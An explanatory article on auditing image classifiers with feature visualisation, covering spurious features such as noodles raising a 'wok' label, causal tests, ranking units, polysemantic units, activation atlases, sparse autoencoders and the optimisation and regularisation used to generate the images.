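# Auditing image classifiers with feature visualisation

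## What the audit asks and what feature visualisation shows

Feature visualisation generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a neural network, so that a person can look at them and work out what that part responds to. The core idea dates from 2009, and researchers have applied it mostly to image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An auditor can use the generated images to form a hypothesis about which things in a picture lead a classifier to a given label, and then test it on real photographs.

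A classifier can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites the example of a network that learned to tell camels from cows. Most of the cows in its training photographs were in green pasture, so the network associated pasture with cows and failed on cows standing on sandy beaches.

### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, appears most often. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition.

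A picture enters such a network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes its output, or activation, from the outputs of the layer before. In a convolutional network like InceptionV1, each unit applies the same computation to every overlapping patch of the picture, so it produces a grid of activations. The values are high where the patch contains what the unit responds to. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and units in late layers to objects or parts of objects.

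The last layer before the output condenses all this into one list of activations a₁, a₂, … aₙ. (In ResNet-50, another common classifier, the list has 2,048 entries.) The network then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every label:

logit of Y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Each label has its own weights w and constant b, which are learned in training. A unit counts as evidence for the label if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. A final step, the softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a fall in the logit of "frying pan" can raise the probability of "wok" without any new evidence for a wok.

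### Three kinds of picture

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image. Starting from random noise, an optimisation procedure calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation of a chosen unit, adjusts the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. The target can also be a combination of units or the logit of a label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 steps for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*.

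Auditors also work with two other kinds of picture. An attribution heatmap marks the regions of one photograph that contributed most to the score of a label. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and the heatmap highlights the snow, the user learns that the snow mattered in that photograph, but has to extrapolate to others. Dataset examples are real images from a collection that activate a unit strongly. They cover many ordinary pictures, but objects in ordinary pictures often appear together. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a unit whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball. Nobody can tell from those images whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both.

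Optimisation has an advantage over dataset examples when a unit responds to a ball but not to the dog beside it, because nothing in the procedure favours adding the dog to the image. Olah and colleagues therefore argue that the generated image separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. But a unit may respond to several different things, and a single optimised image may show only one of them, while a range of dataset examples would show the variety.

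### Woks, noodles and the idea of an audit

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected activations from a million ImageNet pictures, averaged similar ones, and made a feature visualisation of each average. When they compared the visualisations that support "frying pan" with those that support "wok", they noticed something resembling noodles on the wok side. InceptionV1 might therefore classify a pan as a wok because the picture contains noodles. They guessed that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

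Singla and Feizi call a feature core if it is always part of the definition of the object, and spurious if it is likely to occur alongside the object without being part of it. For a wok, the round, deep shape is a core feature and noodles are a spurious one. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use "spurious" more strictly. They call a feature that merely accompanies the object "correlated". It becomes spurious once the classifier has picked it up, and harmful if it can trigger the label when the object is not in the picture. Their standard example is the bird feeder, which by itself causes several ImageNet classifiers to predict "hummingbird". They also note that people use context to become more confident, so an auditor who finds that noodles slightly raise the "wok" score has not necessarily found a fault.

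The proposal to use such pictures for auditing comes from the same work. OpenAI, whose researchers had built the activation atlases with researchers at Google, announced them in a 2019 post that compared neural networks with ordinary software. Engineers can review every path through a critical program's code before deploying it, but they mostly could not do this with neural networks, and OpenAI wrote that "our lack of understanding handicaps our ability to audit neural networks". It gave the noodles as an example of a feature that is correlated with the correct answer without causing it, and compared the error to those that matter for fairness and bias.

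A year later, in a broader policy report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that AI developers and funding bodies support interpretability research "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing". They expected interpretability to become a key component of audits in sensitive domains. The report mentions feature visualisation only in a parenthesis in an appendix, as one example of research on a model's internal components. Brundage, Avin and colleagues also warned that interpretability without sufficient rigour could produce misleading explanations and so serve "unjustified trust". They noted that it is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to a model because nobody has an independent record of how the model works. Neither document set out a procedure for auditing a classifier with feature visualisations.

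### What "noodles lead to 'wok'" can mean

An audit needs a claim that a test could refute. "Feature F leads to label Y" is still too vague because it can be read in at least three ways.

One is sufficiency, which means that adding F raises Y. The auditor adds noodles to pictures that have none and that the classifier does not label "wok", then counts how often the label changes to "wok". Another is necessity, which means that removing F lowers Y. The auditor removes the noodles from pictures that the classifier does label "wok", then counts how often the label changes. Both ideas come from the general theory of causation. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of sufficiency, in a medical example, as the chance that a healthy person who was not exposed to some hazard would have fallen ill if exposed. The probability of necessity is the chance that a person who was exposed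 and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure, which is often the question in a lawsuit. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) applies both definitions to image attributes and classifier outputs.

A feature can be sufficient for a label without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier labels an image "wok" when it detects either a round, deep pan or noodles. Noodles are then sufficient, but removing them from a photograph of a real wok doesn't change the label. If the label requires both a pan and noodles, removing the noodles loses the label, but adding noodles to a picture of a bicycle doesn't produce it.

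Sufficiency also depends on what else is in the picture. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that preserve a classifier's answer when a mask covers everything else. After finding such a set for one photograph of a ladybird, they uncovered a few more pixels of the photograph, and ResNet-50's answer changed from "ladybug" to "eft", a young newt, although it labelled the complete photograph correctly. In another case the sufficient pixels gave "washbasin" with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole picture. So a result for noodles on a blank background does not carry over to noodles in the corner of a photograph of a frying pan, or the reverse.

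The third reading is the average effect:

E[p(Y | image with F) − p(Y | same image without F)]

The feature's effect is the label's probability with the feature present minus its probability with the feature absent, averaged over pairs of images that differ only in that feature. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define this quantity as E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)], where f is the classifier's output for image I and C records whether the feature is present. The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone adds or removes the feature and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. This is different from comparing photographs that happen to contain noodles with photographs that don't.

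The same average effect can result from very different changes in individual images. Suppose that adding noodles to 100 pictures of frying pans raises the probability of "wok" from 0.30 to 0.34 in each, while "frying pan" stays ahead. The average effect is 0.04 and no label changes. Now suppose that the noodles raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in five pictures and have no effect in the other 95. The average effect is again 0.04, but the classifier now labels five of the pans as woks. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. The average also depends on which images the auditor used and how the noodles were added, so a usable audit claim has to specify both, along with the network and the measure.

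### From the visualisation to the label

A feature visualisation measures none of these quantities. Inferring the claim about woks from the generated image takes three steps, and each can fail independently.

The visualisation has to show noodles. A person judges whether it does, and a tangle of pale strands that they identify as noodles might instead be rope or a fringe.

The unit has to respond to noodles in ordinary images. A generated image differs from a photograph, and a high activation on it does not guarantee a high activation on a photograph of a plate of food. *Learned Features* states that such images do not prove that a unit has learned a given concept, and that they can give people the illusion of understanding the network.

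The unit also has to affect the score for "wok". In the last layer before the output, a unit's contribution to the logit is its activation times its weight. For earlier layers, Carter and colleagues approximated the contribution as the activation times the rate at which the logit rises with the activation. One unit can support many labels. Units with noodle-like visualisations, for example, strongly supported "carbonara", which is also an ImageNet class. A unit matters to a confusion between the two pans if it adds more to "wok" than to "frying pan", and in this case the difference was fairly small.

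Even an auditor who has established all three links knows only one of the many contributions to the "wok" score. Noodles change the activations of many units at once, and some of those units might lower the score. Only a test on images with the noodles added or removed measures the total effect. In principle, such a test doesn't need visualisation, but someone would first have to think of testing noodles. Carter and colleagues credit their visualisations with revealing features worth testing before anyone knew to look for them.

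### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to count its correct answers on a test set of labelled images held back from training. Test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so both sets can contain the same misleading patterns. If every wok in the test set contains noodles and no frying pan does, a classifier that goes by the shape of the pan scores 100 per cent, and so does one that goes by the noodles. To tell them apart, an auditor needs images of empty woks and of frying pans full of noodles, which the test set lacks.

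Training does little to stop a classifier from relying on the shortcut. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), an ordinary classifier can use a spurious feature to classify most of its training images correctly and confidently. Those images then contribute little to learning the core features, and the network fits the remaining exceptions individually.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, both with high test accuracy. They used an image generator to alter one attribute of a face at a time, kept the altered images that lowered the classifier's score by more than 40 per cent, and had a vision-language model judge whether each alteration was relevant to glasses. For a ResNet-50 trained in full on the task, 86 of the 415 images kept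 (21 per cent) involved an irrelevant attribute, such as eyebrow height or clothing. For a vision transformer with most of its weights frozen, 113 of 168 did (67 per cent), and face width and lighting were among the main irrelevant attributes. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because the generator cannot alter one attribute in perfect isolation, but the gap is large for two models that would have looked equally good on test accuracy.

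The wok class in ImageNet is a similar case. Singla and Feizi took units that respond to woks, had crowdworkers sort them into core and spurious, and added noise to the image regions that activated each unit, using 65 training images per unit. A standard ResNet-50 labels about 71 per cent of the training woks correctly. Noise on the regions for a core unit lowered that figure by 3 percentage points, while noise of about the same overall strength on the regions for a spurious unit lowered it by 46. This is a rough test of necessity, and the spurious unit need not be one that responds to noodles, but the classifier evidently depended heavily on something other than the wok.

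The data alone also can't show that a network relies on a feature. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90 per cent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of the vertical bars green. The network could have used colour as a shortcut, but when the experimenters swapped the colours, its answers stayed the same, and the average effect of colour was zero. An interpretability method that works from correlations nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. Likewise, the noodles in ImageNet's wok pictures are only a reason to test whether a classifier relies on noodles.

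### What people do and what the computer does

The computer runs the images through the network, ranks the units by their contribution to a label, generates the visualisations, finds the dataset examples, draws the heatmaps, and finally counts how often a label changes. A person chooses the label to investigate, looks at the pictures, names the feature, decides whether it belongs to the object, and designs the test.

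Neuhaus and colleagues used software to visualise 128 combinations of units for each class and keep the ten whose generated images the classifier assigned to that class most confidently. A researcher then viewed each of the ten visualisations next to five training images with heatmaps, and marked the combination as spurious if the visualisation, images and heatmaps all pointed to something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then checked the combinations marked as spurious. Singla and Feizi had five crowdworkers make the same kind of judgement for each unit and used the majority answer.

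AI systems have begun to do some of the auditing work that people did. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) proposes a feature, generates test images with and without it, and revises its hypothesis based on the classifier's scores. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that needs no human annotation. It flags features that the network weights heavily for a class but that seldom occur with that class in a less biased set of images. Someone still has to define what counts as a wrong reason. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents inspect rows of chest X-rays to audit a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Every patient with the condition in its training data also had a chest drain, so the classifier could detect the treatment instead of the disease.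 The researchers explained this in the prompt, so the agents did not have to work it out.

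## Choosing which parts of the network to visualise for a given label

InceptionV1 passes a picture through about ten layers with hundreds of units each, so an auditor who asks why it labels a pan "wok" cannot study a visualisation of every unit. They have to choose whether to optimise the visualisation for the "wok" logit, units in the last layer before the logits, units in earlier layers, or combinations of units.

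### What each target offers

The logit is the easiest target because the auditor doesn't have to search for it. Optimising the "wok" logit produces an image of things that raise the "wok" score, whichever units they act through. The probability of "wok" is a less suitable target because it can also rise when the scores of other labels fall. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from logits, but leaves open whether this is the reason or the softmax is harder to optimise through. The drawback of the logit is that one image has to represent all the evidence for the label. If the shape of the pan raises the score much more than noodles do, the image may show only pans.

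Units in the last layer divide the evidence for a label into parts, and their weights give the exact amount each part adds. But many of these units respond to something close to a whole class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares what supports "cabbage" at three depths of InceptionV1. The early layer has only vague textures, the middle layer has leaves that could belong to any plant, and the last layer has cabbages. Sand and water, which both support "sandbar", are separate in the middle layer and combined in the last.

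An auditor looking for spurious features wants to see the features behind a label separately, which is a reason to go back a few layers. In a middle layer, Carter and colleagues found separate groups of activations for windows, cranes and water that contributed to the label "fireboat". The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the two classes were easy to tell apart by their background of water or buildings. Going back too far doesn't help, because a simple texture is weak evidence for a label without its surroundings. In early layers the contributions are therefore small, and the label that a unit appears to support most is fairly arbitrary.

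The remaining option is to visualise a combination of units. If a layer has 512 units, its activations at one position in the picture are 512 numbers, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. Any weighted combination of the units is a direction in that space. The optimisation can target a direction as easily as a single unit, but most directions are poor choices. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single units do. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used matrix factorisation to find channels and positions that are active together, which reduced hundreds of channels to a handful of groups. Those groups describe only one picture, so each new picture needs its own. Activation atlases and sparse autoencoders, described below, are methods for finding combinations that hold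 across many pictures.

### Ranking units by their contribution

When a classifier confuses two labels, the auditor ranks last-layer units by multiplying each unit's activation by the difference between its weights for those labels. The table shows an invented example with three units.

| Unit | Activation | Weight for "wok" minus weight for "frying pan" | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
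| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The auditor inspects unit 2 first, although unit 1 is more active. Together, the units contribute 1.6 more to the logit for "wok" than to the logit for "frying pan". The ratio of two labels' softmax probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so if the two labels' constants are equal, "wok" is about five times as probable as "frying pan". Without unit 2, the lead would be 0.7 and "wok" would still be about twice as probable, so the top-ranked unit doesn't necessarily determine which label wins.

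These figures measure each activation from zero, which is not always the natural baseline. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 0.5 in typical pictures of pans and unit 2 an activation of 1.4. Measured from those values, unit 1 contributes 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 in this picture and unit 2 only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the order reverses. An auditor also has to decide whether to rank units for one photograph or by their average contribution over many photographs with the same label. The average suits a claim about the label in general, but it can hide a unit that matters in only a few pictures.

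For earlier layers, the approximation that Carter and colleagues used comes from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*:

contribution ≈ h · ∇logit

Here h is the list of activations at one position, and ∇logit is the list of rates at which the logit rises with each activation. In the last layer, each rate is that activation's weight, so the formula again gives the exact result.

In earlier layers, the rate may hold only for small changes in activation. Suppose a unit adds nothing to the logit until its activation passes 1, and then adds 2 for every further unit of activation. At an activation of 1.5 it adds 1.0, but the rate at that point is 2, so the formula gives 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, three times the true contribution. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues considered the method well founded between adjacent layers, where the connection is essentially linear. In their experience, it was also much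 more consistent between high-level units and the output than between pixels and the output, but they gave no measurements.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives measurements for a different kind of network, the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and passes information between all of them at every layer. For 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the researchers used gradients to select the neurons in each layer that mattered most to the label, then calculated how much of the label's score those neurons could account for without the rest. In a transformer trained on labelled images, neurons selected with ordinary gradients accounted for 23.0 per cent of the score, averaged over selections of different sizes, compared with 24.9 per cent for neurons picked at random. When the researchers corrected the gradients for noise and followed the connections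 from layer to layer, the figure rose to 61.4 per cent. In CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the same changes raised it only to 32.4 per cent. An auditor of a transformer should therefore check a ranking based on ordinary gradients before trusting it.

An auditor can check a unit's effect by changing its activation and measuring the change in the label's logit. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran validation images through a ResNet-50 and doubled the activation of each unit in the last layer before the logits, one unit at a time. They kept the ten units whose doubling raised the target label's logit most on average. In that layer the method gives the same ranking as activation times weight, since doubling an activation a adds exactly a × w to the logit. In an earlier layer it would measure the actual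 change in the logit, including the effects of the layers in between, but it would need a separate run for every unit. Doubling an activation can also give a different result from removing it. For the unit with a threshold, doubling the activation raises the logit by 3.0, while setting it to zero lowers the logit by only 1.0. An auditor who wants to claim that a unit is necessary should set its activation to zero.

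Casper and colleagues then compared the targets by asking people to identify features from visualisations. They had planted 12 faults in the network, each linking one of these features to a wrong label. Visualising the wrong label's logit helped people more than visualising the ten selected units. The researchers suggest this is likely because a network usually recognises a feature through a pattern across many units, and because several of the ten units have little to do with the fault and distract the viewer. The result is a good reason to look at the logit first, but a weaker one for features like the noodles. Planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong association, which may dominate the logit's image in a way that a modest association with noodles would not.

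### Units that respond to several things

A ranking identifies units that matter, but the auditor still has to work out which image features each unit responds to. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit does not seem to respond to some subtle property that cats and cars share.

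Suppose that unit 2 in the example responds to both noodles and wicker. In a photograph of an empty pan on a wicker mat, it can contribute the same 0.9 to "wok". If the visualisation shows only noodles, the auditor will wrongly attribute this contribution to noodles. The calculated contribution is correct for the unit as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the unit responded to noodles or wicker. The ambiguity grows when the auditor traces the cause back through the network. *Zoom In* points out that a connection between two units with five meanings each represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

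The same arrangement can also hide a feature that matters. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. If a network spread its information about noodles over nine units that each contributed 0.1 to "wok", together they would contribute as much as unit 2, but none would rank near the top.

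Sometimes the different objects that a feature responds to look alike. Carter and colleagues found activations that strongly supported "steam locomotive" and also helped identify a "scuba diver", apparently because an air tank is round, shiny and metallic. Others responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. An auditor who names such a feature after the first object that comes to mind will describe it too narrowly.

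### Activation atlases

An activation atlas visualises combinations of units that are active together when the network processes real pictures, rather than single units. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is less of a problem here, because the other active units usually differ between the two.

To build an activation atlas, Carter and colleagues recorded one layer's activations at one random position, away from the edges, in each of a million training images. This gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers, which a program called UMAP arranged on a flat map so that similar lists lay close together. They drew a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell and visualised each average. They also estimated how much each list contributed to every label, averaged these contributions within each cell, and marked the cell's image with the label that had the highest average.

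The map of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, plants, buildings, text and people. An auditor can learn from parts of it before choosing a label. The water region contains no visible animals, yet its cells support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", so the network uses the setting as evidence for the animal. The people in the visualisations have nearly uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspected reflected the training data.

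To visualise a single label, Carter and colleagues kept only the activations that contribute to it and arranged them on a new map. They could filter the activations in two ways. The stricter filter keeps an activation only if it supports that label more than any other. This picks up background features with small effects but discards anything that mainly supports another label. Fish, for instance, contribute to "snorkel" but may contribute more to the label for some kind of fish. The other filter keeps activations that contribute strongly to the label, even if they support another label more. An auditor checking whether noodles contribute to "wok" needs this second filter, because the noodle-like activations also strongly support "carbonara" and the first filter could remove them. Carter and colleagues report that the atlas for "ibex" shows rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur,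 and that the one for "red fox" includes woods and snow.

To compare two labels, the researchers arranged the activations from left to right by the difference between their contributions to each label. The noodle activations lay near the middle, which fits the modest effect of pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan.

An atlas can show only what the sample contains. If no picture in the sample has a certain sticker on a pan, the atlas will not reveal that the sticker produces the label "wok". The researchers found that 100,000 activations were often enough, but a larger sample from the same collection would not add the missing kind of picture. A large grid cell can also hide a small group of unusual activations by averaging them with others. UMAP and the alternative program, t-SNE, can produce different maps from the same data, and each is sensitive to its settings. The average of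 a cell is also not guaranteed to be close to an activation that the network really produces. Clustering the activations directly would come closer to guaranteeing this, but when the team tried it, the images looked worse and were harder to interpret.

Two atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, and the researchers said that viewers can learn little about how two slightly different networks differ from their atlases. An auditor who wants to check whether retraining removed a fault would need another method.

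### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates strengths z₁, z₂, … zₘ and uses them to rebuild x:

x ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The autoencoder learns the directions d and the constant c, usually with more directions than the layer has units. It is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping most of the strengths at or near zero. Ideally, each direction will then correspond to one thing, so that noodles and wicker get separate directions even if they share a unit.

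The same ranking method also works for the autoencoder's directions. In the last layer, direction k contributes zₖ(w · dₖ) to a label's logit, where zₖ is the direction's activation, dₖ is its vector, and w is the list of the label's weights. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also contributes to the logit, but that part isn't assigned to any direction.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder on the last layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten classes, then made feature visualisations of the autoencoder's directions. One visualisation showed round objects with the texture of a golf ball. Another direction responded to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. When Flovik weakened it by editing the network's weights, accuracy on petrol pumps fell but accuracy on churches hardly changed, presumably because the network can also recognise churches by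 their steeples and stained glass. So a direction can be active for two labels but matter to only one of them. This is a reason for caution about choosing directions for each class by their average activation, as Flovik did, without considering the label's weights.

In the largest study of readability, the one on vision transformers, researchers labelled about 6,600 directions by hand, from every layer of three networks. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated directions as more interpretable than single neurons in all layers, though less so in the middle layers than at either end. Selected directions also accounted for more of a label's score than selected neurons did, at 94.1 per cent against 61.4 in the transformer trained on labelled images, and 82.3 against 32.4 in CLIP.

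*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also comes close to an audit. ImageNet pictures of freight cars often contain graffiti. For one such picture, the researchers traced the label back to a direction for freight cars in a late layer, and from there to separate directions for graffiti, containers and wheels in the layer before. They then removed the graffiti direction. They did the same for six other classes with known spurious features and found the feature each time. After the removals, the network was better at telling pictures of the object from pictures that contained only the spurious feature. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. The repair method of Neuhaus and colleagues, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. The researchers knew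 in advance which classes had a problem and started from pictures that contained the spurious feature, so the result shows that the directions can isolate a known fault, but not how often an auditor would find an unknown one.

Other results are less encouraging. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to a classifier of aircraft types and found several recognisable parts of aircraft, but also directions that were polysemantic or only roughly located in the picture. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. All the autoencoders worked well by the usual standard, reproducing between 89 and 99 per cent of the variation in the activations. To measure readability, the researchers gave a language model captions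 of image patches and the strength of a direction in each patch, and had it describe what the direction responded to. The model then used its description to predict the strengths in other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and true strengths ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect.

Some of that shortfall may come from the captions, which lose visual detail. In a survey covering two directions, the language model's scores correlated with human participants' scores (0.62), but only 14 images were usable, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. A second measure of whether each direction represents one thing was also low throughout, and it did not correlate with the first. An auditor therefore can't choose a good autoencoder from a single score.

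In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, so that a researcher can check whether the matching direction changes. Only two of the measures they tested, both their own, reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They also found that adding more directions can worsen the match with the attributes, so an auditor who fails to find a direction for noodles may not find one by training a larger autoencoder.

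Researchers can give a direction the wrong name even when it has a single meaning. They often name a direction by looking at the patches where it is most active, but in a transformer each patch also carries information from the rest of the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined the first 100 directions in each layer of a CLIP network and compared where each was active with the parts of the image that caused the activity. The two rarely differed in early layers, but in layer 22 they differed for about 14 per cent of the directions. One direction was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the activity was caused by spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the direction responded to the pills only when a frowning face was also present.

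## Making the visualisations

After choosing a target, such as the "wok" logit or a unit that contributes to it, the auditor generates an image that activates that target. Activation maximisation does this with the same calculations that train a network, but adjusts the image instead of the weights.

### The algorithm

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the target's activation.
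3. Calculate the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the activation would rise with each pixel value.
4. Change every pixel slightly, in proportion to its rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the update in step 4 as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the target's activation, ∂f(x)/∂x is the gradient, and η is the step size. If η is 0.1 and a pixel's rate is 0.5, the pixel's value rises by 0.05. Zhu and Cangelosi took 1,000 steps for each image. The procedure climbs towards a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

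In practice, researchers almost always add constraints, and the goal becomes

x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

"Argmax" means the image x that makes the rest of the formula as large as possible, and x* is that image. If the target is a channel, f(x) is the sum or average of its grid of activations. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image departs from some standard of what images should look like. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, from no effect at λ = 0 to almost completely outweighing the activation when λ is very high.

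*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this formula to an ImageNet classifier, with a label's logit as f and the sum of the squared pixel values as R. Researchers still visualise labels by maximising logits. For example, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) does this for classifiers that identify tissue types in pathology images.

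Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the label's probability, but the images were less distinct. They had expected this because of the other labels' influence on a probability. Suppose that "wok" and "frying pan" both have a logit of 5 and the other labels are negligible, so each pan has a probability of 0.5. Raising the "wok" logit to 8 increases its probability to 0.95, but so does lowering the "frying pan" logit to 2, which adds nothing wok-like to the image. The gradient contains both effects:

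∇ log p(wok) = ∇ logit(wok) − Σ p(k) ∇ logit(k)

The sum covers all the labels k, and subtracting it pushes down whichever labels are currently probable.

This can help when two labels are very similar. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the images for the logits of "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" were almost indistinguishable. Maximising the probabilities instead gave distinct patterns in preliminary tests, although the team could not yet fully interpret them. An auditor comparing the two pans could similarly maximise the "wok" logit minus the "frying pan" logit. Anything in the resulting image might then be evidence for a wok or against a frying pan.

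### Why unconstrained images are full of noise

Without constraints, the algorithm produces fine, high-contrast patterns that activate the target strongly but mean nothing to a person. This happens partly because small changes add up across many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the activation changes at a rate of 0.001 with each value, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 1.5. A viewer would barely notice a shift of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label, exploit the same sensitivity.

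The structure of the network also favours fine patterns. Many layers skip positions as they move across the image, or merge neighbouring values into one. Calculating the gradient back through these layers gives some pixels larger values than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important but incomplete explanation of the fine patterns.

These patterns may be more than noise. According to an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, nobody has conclusively shown that they are absent from natural images, so classifiers might use them. Removing them makes the visualisation easier to read, but could also remove something the classifier relies on.

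### Three constraints and their costs

A frequency penalty targets the noise directly. "Frequency" here refers to how rapidly the brightness changes across the image. A common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, for all neighbouring pixels i and j

The penalty is close to zero for a smooth surface and high for a fine checkerboard. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, and a tangle of noodles consists largely of thin edges, so a strong penalty could erase the feature the auditor is looking for. A bilateral filter, which smooths the image but preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

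Another method is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. Noise tends to depend on the exact position of each pixel, so it stops activating the target when the image moves, but larger shapes still activate it. For InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Flovik combined random transformations with penalties on total variation and pixel size to visualise the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Transformations lower the activation, because the image has to activate the target in many positions. Deeper networks need more and larger transformations.

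The third method represents the image as a sum of broad and fine waves instead of pixels. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave, and the computer adjusts these numbers, scaled so that fine waves change more slowly than broad ones. Every image remains possible and the peaks stay where they were, but the search may end at a different peak. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this method only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The optimisation kept improving when they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not finished when they stopped it. The image an auditor sees therefore depends partly on when the search stops.

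### Image generators as a source of error

A much stronger constraint is to allow only images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator, G, that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a classifier. They searched for the best input to the generator, a list of numbers y called a code:

y* = argmax f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and the visualisation is the image G(y*). The results looked almost like photographs.

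The image for "lawn mower" included grass. Nguyen and colleagues argued that grass in a generated image makes it more likely that the classifier has learned to respond to grass. But a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might add grass even if the classifier doesn't respond to it. Similarly, one trained on photographs of woks full of noodles could add noodles even if the classifier responds only to the pan.

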